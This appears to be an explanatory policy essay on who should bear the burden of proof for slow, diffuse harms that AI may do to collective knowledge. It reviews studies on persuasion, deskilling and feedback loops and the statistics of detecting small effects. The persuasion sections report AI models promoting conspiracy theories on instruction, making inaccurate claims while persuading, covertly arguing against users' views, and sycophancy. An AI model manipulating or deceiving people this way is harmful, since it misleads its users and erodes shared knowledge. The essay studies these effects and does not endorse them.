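# Who should bear the burden of proof for diffuse epistemic harms from AI

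## What is a burden of proof, and what is a diffuse epistemic harm?

A burden of proof is a legal rule that settles who has to prove a disputed fact and who loses if nobody can prove it. When a government regulates a product, the disputed fact is usually whether the product does harm, and testing can often settle it. Some possible effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on what people know, and on how well they reason, may be too small and slow for tests to detect. While those effects remain unproven, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

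Consider an AI assistant that 300 million people use to answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. Its answers are mostly right. People who use it daily may slowly lose some of their habit of checking what they read, because the answer arrives finished and checking takes time. They may also check as much as before, or more, since the assistant can find a source in seconds. Nobody has shown either. If the company may sell until a regulator proves harm, the assistant stays on the market unchanged. If the company must first prove safety, the same assistant, on the same evidence, stays off it. ("Sale" here includes release to the public free of charge.)

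### The four choices inside a burden of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" confuses even lawyers, because it can refer to two different burdens. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence on a question, and usually to pay for it. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not reach the required level. Justice O'Connor drew this distinction in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a US Supreme Court case about a disabled child's schooling, where she quoted a treatise that calls the phrase one of the "slipperiest" legal terms. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Court had read the phrase in the federal statute on agency procedure to mean persuasion. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis of how courts get their evidence, uses it to mean production.

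A legislature that assigns these two duties must also set the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, for example "more likely than not". It must also set the default rule, which is what the law allows while the question is unproven.

The burden of persuasion alone can decide a case, as the Schaffer case shows. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district's plan for him was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay. An administrative judge put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief.

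Congress had dealt with the other questions separately. Parents could inspect the school's records and, if they disagreed with its evaluation of their child, could get an independent one at public expense. So the district and the public bore much of the cost of producing evidence, even though the parents bore the risk of losing. A default rule, the "stay-put" provision, kept the child in his current placement during the dispute. The duties can fall on opposite sides even on a single issue. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, from an American evidence textbook, gives the example of self-defence. In some places the accused must present evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

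A legislature can also use a presumption, a conclusion that the law draws from a stated fact unless the other side disproves it. Andrew Ondecko, a claimant in *Greenwich Collieries*, had black lung disease after 31 years as a coal miner. He did not have to prove that the mines caused it, because a regulation presumed that link for any miner with the disease and at least ten years' work. On other points, the Labor Department had applied a "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden on whoever proposes a rule or order, "except as otherwise provided by statute". That exception leaves Congress free to put the burden elsewhere for new technology.

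Two invented rules for the assistant show the four choices at work.

| Choice | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence? | The company pays for a yearly study of its users' checking habits | A public agency pays for and runs the study |
| Who loses if the evidence falls short? | The agency | The company |
| How strong must the evidence be? | More likely than not that the assistant weakens checking | Clear and convincing evidence that it does not |
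| What happens meanwhile? | Sale continues | Sale waits |

If the study is inconclusive, the assistant stays on sale under Rule A, even though the company paid for the research, and stays off sale under Rule B, even though the company paid for none. Rule A is a regulator's burden, which means a product may be sold until an authority proves harm. Rule B is a producer's burden, which means a product may not be sold, or stay on sale, until its maker shows that it is acceptably safe. American and European laws on chemicals and medicines have combined these elements in different ways.

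Changing one row alters how people behave. If Rule B let sale continue until the agency decided, the company would still have to persuade the agency, but it would earn money from every month of delay. If Rule A suspended sale during the inquiry, the agency would still have to prove harm, but the company would want a quick decision.

The standard of proof can matter more than which side carries the burden. Let *p* be the probability, once all the evidence is in, that the assistant weakens checking. An agency that must prove harm to a level *s* wins when *p* is greater than *s*. A company that must prove harmlessness to a level *t* wins when 1 − *p* is greater than *t*. If both levels are one half, the side that carries the burden affects the result only when *p* is exactly one half, and O'Connor remarked that very few cases about school placements are that close. Now let *p* be 0.6. An agency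 that must prove harm is more likely than not can restrict the assistant, but an agency that needs a probability of 0.75 cannot. A company that need only show a 0.3 probability of harmlessness can keep selling the assistant, because that probability is 0.4. A company can therefore be better off carrying the burden under a low standard than facing a regulator that must prove harm is more likely than not.

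Real standards of proof are not this numerical, and the calculation assumes that there is enough evidence to give *p* a value. If nobody has studied the question, there is no evidence to weigh. As *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains, a court that cannot search for facts itself must then rule against whichever side had to produce them. In the assistant's case, a lack of studies is more likely than a finely balanced set of them.

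### Epistemic harm

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic risks" for the threats that AI poses to people's shared ability to arrive at true beliefs, think clearly and maintain their common sources of information. Epistemic harm occurs when people actually become less able to form accurate beliefs, reason well or share reliable information. Yang and colleagues describe three main mechanisms.

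Persuasion and manipulation include deliberate misuse, such as using AI to sway voters, deceive customers or radicalise people. They also include unintended effects such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a man asks an AI assistant whether his theory about a vaccine holds up and gets a warm yes, he becomes more certain of it.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as people do with a calculator. Yang and colleagues think AI allows this in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies, with a risk that people's own abilities decline. Plenty of offloading is harmless, but *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers a way to tell when it becomes a problem. Someone who asks an assistant for the arguments for and against a policy still decides what to believe, whereas someone who accepts a claim mainly because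 the assistant endorsed it has handed over that decision too. One such belief can produce others. Someone who lets the assistant settle which news sources are reliable may go on to believe what those sources report on dozens of subjects. A researcher who read every conversation would miss most of those later beliefs, because they never pass through the assistant.

Feedback loops arise because AI output becomes part of what people read and what later AI systems learn from. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI system reporting a news story that other AI systems then take in and spread. If the first report was wrong, a reader who finds it in five places may mistake the copies for independent confirmation. The same paper warns of "monocultures", in which a society favours the same few ways of gathering information, framing problems and evaluating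 evidence. Yang and colleagues see a similar narrowing, and think fragmentation into separate camps may also follow.

They expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. In the assistant example, users who have stopped checking its answers are easier to mislead, and they repeat its errors in text that the next model learns from.

Yang and colleagues base their argument on the risk of decline and do not predict that it will happen. They think AI could greatly improve how people come to know things, though not by default. They want early action because a society needs working institutions to deal with any danger, including this one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the bolder claim that fact-checking, peer review and professional credentials will likely fail against sophisticated synthetic content. The evidence on AI's effects so far is mixed. The question of who should prove what arises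 as soon as serious harm is possible and unproven, so it does not depend on the bolder claim.

### Diffuse harm

A harm is diffuse when it is spread thinly over many people, often with a delay and with several causes, so that nobody can point to a particular victim. Suppose the assistant has 300 million users, who each used to check an average of two doubtful claims a week and now check 1.9. Each person makes about five fewer checks a year, which neither they nor anyone who knows them would notice, but together they make 30 million fewer a week.

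The loss also accumulates. A false claim that nobody caught this year turns up in next year's articles and school essays, and people who have stopped practising a skill take time to recover it. The consequences may come years after the release of a product that contributed to them. By then there will be many other possible causes, including rival assistants, social media, shrinking newspapers and changes in schooling. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the erosion of shared knowledge as the combined effect of many AI deployments, none of which does fundamental damage alone.

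The loss also extends beyond the people who use the assistant. A society's collective knowledge is held in its shared sources, institutions and skills, and goes beyond what any one person knows. Individual checking helps to maintain it. A reader who spots a wrong figure and writes to the newspaper improves the record for people who will never hear of her. If she stops doing this, she saves ten minutes and may be no worse off.

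If an assistant falsely tells a user that a named accountant has a conviction for fraud, and the accountant loses clients, the harm is acute. It is also epistemic, because the user now has a false belief, but it is not diffuse. It has a date, a text and, unlike the 30 million missing checks, a victim who knows what he has lost and has every reason to complain. He might still lose in court, but the court would have a specific claim to decide.

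The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that organisations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse societal harms and so have limited incentive to install safeguards. Kolt is mainly concerned with sudden extreme events, which he compares to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but his point about incentives also applies to a slow loss of checking habits.

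### Acting before sale and paying after injury

The law can control a risky product in two broad ways. It can set conditions that the maker must meet before selling, or it can allow the sale and require the maker to pay for injuries afterwards, which is liability. Premarket approval is a strict form of the first, in which the maker must obtain permission before any sale, based on evidence it supplies. Under liability, the product normally stays on sale and the injured person must prove the case. Post-market monitoring falls between the two. It means collecting evidence on a product's effects once it is on sale, and it can begin before anyone sues.

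The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In a second paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he put the argument into mathematical form. A firm spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm if one happens. Society does best when the firm minimises

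*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

that is, when it keeps adding care until the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected harm. Under liability the firm looks at a different sum. If *q* is the probability that someone sues and *y* is what the firm owns, it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

A firm could do $500 million of harm and has the money to pay for it. If it faces only a 2 per cent chance of being sued, it takes as much care as if the harm were $10 million. Shavell, who had health and environmental risks in mind, noted that people may never sue over harm that is highly dispersed or hard to trace. A harm of $500 million spread over the assistant's 300 million users comes to less than two dollars each.

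Regulation also has a weakness in the model, because the regulator does not know how much harm each firm could do and so sets one standard to suit the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Which system does better depends on the numbers. Shavell found that if lawsuits are fairly likely, it is best to use both, with a lower regulatory standard than if regulation stood alone, because the threat of a suit pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the minimum. If lawsuits are very unlikely, adding liability to regulation brings no benefit.

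By this reasoning, diffuse epistemic harms call for rules that do not depend on a lawsuit. But the model assumes that someone knows the size of the risk. In the basic version, each firm knows the harm it could do, and in an extension, the firm knows one part of it and the regulator another. With the assistant, the company and the regulator may both be ignorant of the risk, and a legislature then has to decide who must find out and what happens to the product until they do.

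## What has been found about AI's effects on collective knowledge?

Researchers have shown that a conversation with an AI model can change what a person believes, towards the truth or away from it, and that people can do worse at a task once AI help stops. Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals over minutes or weeks. Much less evidence covers professions, websites and other shared institutions, and almost none covers a whole society.

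### Persuasion

The largest study of AI persuasion involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked people to rate political statements from 0 to 100, discuss one with a language model, and rate them again. The 19 models had instructions to argue for one side, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people moved 9.4 points further towards that side than a control group that had no such conversation.

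Much of the models' persuasive effect came from facts, or statements that looked like facts. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

The team also used another AI system, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, to check 466,769 of the models' claims. It rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points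 lower. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to make many claims also makes more inaccurate ones. If so, a company could make its assistant less accurate by training it to persuade people, even without intending to deceive anyone.

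A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift in opinion. A successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for longer and compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, but it also wrote 294 words per reply to their 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human conversations from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

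Listeners in the 2026 study were poor at spotting errors. Their sense that the partner trying to persuade them had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This suggests that audiences will not reliably filter out a persuasive model's mistakes.

In both studies, however, researchers paid people to discuss an issue with a model set up to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever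 the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert campaign shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the conversation shifted it by an estimated 21 points.

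One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the treatment group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it. But even those who received the argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much weaker than a long argument. The treatment group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

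The experiment by Velez and colleagues is among the best evidence that fears about AI and elections may be too great, although it did not measure votes. It tested one issue and a deliberately restrained instruction, and the participants knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues also note that a small effect could matter in a close election. They did not test a slant that runs through an assistant's answers on hundreds of subjects for years. They expect that outside auditors would detect a broad slant more easily, which is plausible, but someone would have to run the audits.

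### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

The same ability to marshal facts can correct people's mistakes. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues (2026) varied what the AI could do to find out why. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without factual evidence and arguments, so it seems to come mainly from relevant counterevidence.

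These dialogues also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about recent events, which fact-checkers have had little time to address. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, one on the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and one on the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Participants described a conspiracy theory in their own words and then talked with an AI that argued against it. Afterward, their belief was about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than that of people who chatted about something irrelevant. It was also about 6 points lower than that of people who read a fixed list of information, so the conversation itself had an effect.

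An AI can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. That version's safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting the theory, which it attempted in 97 per cent of cases.

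The team then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief still fell by 11 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but rose by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. In conversations promoting a theory, the share of plainly false claims dropped from 23 per cent to 6 per cent. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, which used a model without safeguards, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

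A single sentence of instruction removed most of the harm in these experiments, but people who want to spread falsehoods would leave that sentence out. They would also have little trouble keeping their audience's goodwill. In the first experiment, compared with participants whose AI told them the truth, those whose AI promoted the theory rated the AI's arguments more highly, found it more collaborative and trusted AI more afterwards.

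### Offloading and the loss of skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on offloading. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked on a set of problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which had been given the answers, while a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

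| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. The team excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without being able to do fractions. The rule may therefore have removed weaker participants from the control group while leaving them in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping between the groups in that experiment could have been due to chance. The reading experiment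 found a larger gap, but its sample was much smaller.

How people used the assistant may matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways.

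The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants took the test immediately after losing access to the AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months. The gap between the groups may also reflect a missed chance to improve rather than the loss of an existing ability, because the control group had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many in the AI group had not. Missed practice is a serious matter for a child learning fractions, but it may not be for an adult who learned them decades ago.

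Experiments in education have had similar results. Liu and colleagues describe one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version that acted as a tutor reduced the damage. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

Surveys have produced more striking claims that their data cannot support. Gerlich (2025), in *AI tools in society*, found that people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking, and presented cognitive offloading as the link between the two. Liu and colleagues classify this study as correlational. The correlation could arise because AI weakens people's thinking or because people who find reasoning difficult use AI more often.

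A third factor could produce the same result. Suppose a survey covers 100 younger people, who average 60 on a thinking test, and 100 older people, who average 70, and AI has no effect on anyone. If 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones are heavy users, the heavy users will average 62 and the light users 68, a gap due entirely to age. A researcher can adjust for age, but not for every difference between people who like AI and people who avoid it. Including offloading in the analysis as the link between AI use and lower scores does not help, because younger people might also offload more, which would produce the same statistical chain. Random assignment solves the problem because the two groups then differ only by chance before anyone uses the AI.

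Evidence from a working profession is harder to get, and the best of it comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI tools that highlight possible growths on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after AI use became routine. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

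The Polish researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. For example, a change in the mix of patients could lower the detection rate even if every doctor were as skilled as before.

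A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with the AI and 36.3 per cent after. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss of skill.

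Sample size alone does not easily explain the difference between the two studies. The Polish fall amounts to multiplying the odds of a detection by about 0.73. The corresponding figure was 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for the inexperienced ones (0.79 to 1.34). A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one remains possible. The comparison is rough, because the studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian doctors also went through the phases in a fixed order, so learning on the job could have hidden some loss, particularly among the inexperienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

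Any loss of skill has to be weighed against what the tools add when in use. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. Access to AI does not always improve judgement, though. In an earlier trial on written cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Unaided skill still matters because, in other experiments in the review, accuracy dropped sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

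### Feedback loops and shared sources

Feedback loops have received much less direct testing than persuasion or offloading. To test them, researchers would need to follow AI output into the public record and then into what people and later models learn from it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote some or all of the text in about 9 per cent of US news articles. The estimate measures how common AI text is in one important source, but not whether readers know less as a result, and AI may have improved some of those articles.

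Yang and colleagues conclude that feedback loops already make ideas and writing more alike. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their stories less diverse as a group. Only someone who compared the stories would notice the loss of diversity. The experiment covered only one round of writing, so it demonstrates only the first step of a feedback loop.

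Shared sources may also shrink because people stop contributing to them. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. These comparisons are much stronger evidence that AI caused the decline than a before-and-after count would be.

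A public answer on Stack Overflow helps everyone who later searches for it and can help train the next AI model, while a private answer from a chatbot helps one person. The fall in activity therefore reduces this shared source, but it may not reduce knowledge overall, because programmers who went to ChatGPT presumably got many of their answers faster. The researchers counted posts and did not test what programmers knew.

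In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, Andrew Peterson (2025) uses a mathematical model to explore how AI could affect public knowledge over the longer term. People in the model can learn in the traditional way, which gives them access to the full range of knowledge, or through AI, which is cheaper but favours common ideas over unusual ones. As more people choose AI, the public's picture of the world narrows. In the model's basic version, a 20 per cent discount on AI leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount would. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how well people recognise the value of the unusual ideas they are missing. The model shows that a collapse is possible, but it doesn't include measurements of one.

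### Three levels of evidence

The findings can be sorted by how much of society they cover, but broader findings are not necessarily more reliable. The Swedish screening trial covers only one programme but, unlike the Polish study, used random assignment.

| Level | Signs of harm | Signs of benefit or little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in individuals in experiments | AI raises belief in conspiracy theories; people solve fewer problems after AI help stops | AI lowers belief in conspiracy theories; eight weeks of covert persuasion barely change opinions |
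| Observed in one institution or platform | Polish doctors find fewer growths without AI; activity on Stack Overflow falls | Norwegian doctors show no loss of skill; Swedish screening finds more cancers |
| Inferred for society as a whole | Shared knowledge narrows, and people reason less well | Citizens become better informed, and fewer hold false beliefs |

Multiplying a first-level effect by the number of users is not enough to estimate the effect at the third level. People talk to one another, correct mistakes and ignore much of what they hear, and the same assistant may mislead them at one time and correct them at another. Effects can vary greatly even within the first level. In the covert persuasion experiment, Velez and colleagues replaced one open argument with eight weeks of something closer to everyday use, and the effect shrank by about nine-tenths. An effect could also grow between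 the first level and the third if people repeat what an assistant told them or if small losses of skill accumulate. Liu and colleagues warn of profound cumulative effects, but only if their findings hold over longer periods.

None of these studies measured a change in how much a whole society knows or how well it reasons. The evidence at the third level consists only of a model, estimates of how far AI text has spread, and arguments from smaller findings. The optimistic claims in the bottom row of the table have no more direct evidence than the pessimistic ones.

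## Why are these harms hard for anyone to prove?

Researchers trying to settle whether AI weakens a society's knowledge would have to detect small changes across very many people, including some who never use AI, and follow those people for years while companies replaced the products. They would also have to agree on what to measure and obtain data that companies mostly keep to themselves. A regulator trying to prove harm faces all of these obstacles, and a company trying to prove safety faces most of them.

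### Small effects

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations and call the result *d*. Suppose they randomly assign some people to use the AI assistant and others to go without it, and later test how well both groups check claims. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

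*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers who use these conventional settings treat a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect.

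Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, takes 392 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.02 takes a hundred times as many, or 39,200, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of *d*.

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is only 0.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, but it could still matter across the assistant's 300 million users. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of users cannot recognise a crude fake. If the assistant lowers everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations, the share who cannot recognise one rises to about 10.35 per cent, which adds roughly a million people. The covert persuasion campaign run by Velez and colleagues moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, so effects this small are plausible.

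Most studies are far too small to find such an effect. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of research on training health professionals, in which the median study had 25 participants and fewer than 1 per cent of studies had 80 per cent power to detect an effect as small as 0.2. When a small study does report a significant result, it is more likely to be false or exaggerated, because only an unusually large estimate reaches significance. A field of small studies can therefore produce many null results and a few alarming ones, even if the true effect is the same in all of them.

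### Effects on people who do not use AI

The formula also assumes that one person's use of the assistant has no effect on anyone else in the study. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites the failure of this assumption as one reason why trials of social media give small or conflicting results. If researchers switch one user to a feed without algorithmic ranking, she still sees posts that the algorithm chose for her friends and that they then shared, so the trial understates the algorithm's influence. In a nationwide Facebook experiment, messages about voting led to 60,000 additional votes among the people who received them and another 280,000 through their friends.

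AI has similar spillovers, since people without an assistant still read emails and articles that others wrote with one. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes the effect of one person giving up a technology from the effect of everyone giving it up. Suppose that using an assistant lowers a person's score by 0.02 standard deviations, and that living among users lowers everyone's score by a further 0.03. A trial would compare users, who have lost 0.05, with non-users, who have lost 0.03, and find an effect of only 0.02. A trial could also overstate the effect on society if people correct one another's mistakes.

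Researchers can capture many spillovers by assigning whole communities, so that everyone in a town has the assistant or nobody does. Felton thinks such trials may prove invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. But people in the same community tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

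where *m* is the number of people in each community and *ρ*, the within-community correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between communities. With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 10.99.

| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group, assigned individually | Communities of 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 5 |
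| 0.1 | 1,568 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 69 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 431 |

To detect an effect of 0.02, the trial would need 862 communities and 862,000 people in all. Larger communities would barely help, because at this correlation the trial would still need at least 392 communities per group, however many people each one contained. There are only 50 American states and 27 members of the European Union.

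The number of communities needed per group depends heavily on the correlation. It would be nearly 2,000 at a correlation of 0.05, but 79 at 0.001, which a government might manage. The protocol for a Vietnamese depression trial, *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.05. A feasible trial could also detect larger effects, and Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues cite experiments that randomised Reddit communities and municipalities.

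### The same arithmetic for the producer

Making the company prove safety would not reduce the sample size a study needs. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the law would have to set a largest acceptable effect, such as 0.02, and the company would have to rule out anything larger. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, point out that for continuous outcomes such as test scores, ruling out a difference takes the same sample size as detecting one, if researchers use the usual two-sided confidence intervals.

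With 39,200 people per group, the estimate has a margin of error of 0.014. The regulator proves harm if the estimate is above 0.014, because the whole confidence interval is then above zero. If the true harm is 0.02, this happens 80 per cent of the time. The company proves safety if the estimate is below 0.006, because the whole interval is then below 0.02. If the true harm is zero, this also happens 80 per cent of the time.

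If the trial has a tenth as many people, each side's chance of proving its case falls to 14 per cent, even when it is right. If the true harm is 0.01, each side has only a 29 per cent chance even in the full-size trial, and neither side proves its claim in the remaining 42 per cent of cases. Whichever side bears the burden of proof will therefore often fail to meet it.

Study quality, however, affects the two sides differently. Imprecise tests, spillovers and participants who ignore their instructions usually pull the estimate towards zero, which makes it harder for a regulator to show a difference and easier for a company to rule one out. Dunn and colleagues describe the same concern in medicine, where patients who do not take their assigned drug can make an inferior treatment look as good as the standard one. A law that puts the burden of proof on the company therefore needs rules about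 study design as well as sample size.

### Comparison groups and time

A trial of long-term effects needs people who have not already used the product. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to find non-users of social media who represent the general population. Researchers often ask existing users to stop for a few weeks instead, but this measures only the effect of stopping. Long-time users of a language app who stopped for a week would keep most of their fluency, even if the app had taught them a lot. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found an effect on people who switched to the algorithmic feed but none on people who switched away from it.

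AI researchers already have trouble finding people willing to go without AI. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, reported on a trial in which programmers' tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The trial measured speed, but people would probably also resist giving up AI for a study of reasoning.

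METR's results also changed quickly. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In the later study, programmers from the first took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

The researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias see this as a general problem. In a University of Cambridge account of their work, Matias says that technology products change daily or weekly and that research can be out of date before scientists finish it. If the assistant's maker replaces its model every six months, a five-year study covers ten models. A company facing evidence of harm can answer that it no longer sells most of them. But a company that has proved one model safe may have proved little about the next.

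Researchers can sometimes avoid these problems by using events they did not arrange. Some used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges to estimate its effect on mental health, and the study of Stack Overflow similarly used countries with limited access to ChatGPT for comparison. Such comparisons are less reliable when the places with early access differ in other ways from the places without it.

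### Many producers and no agreed measure

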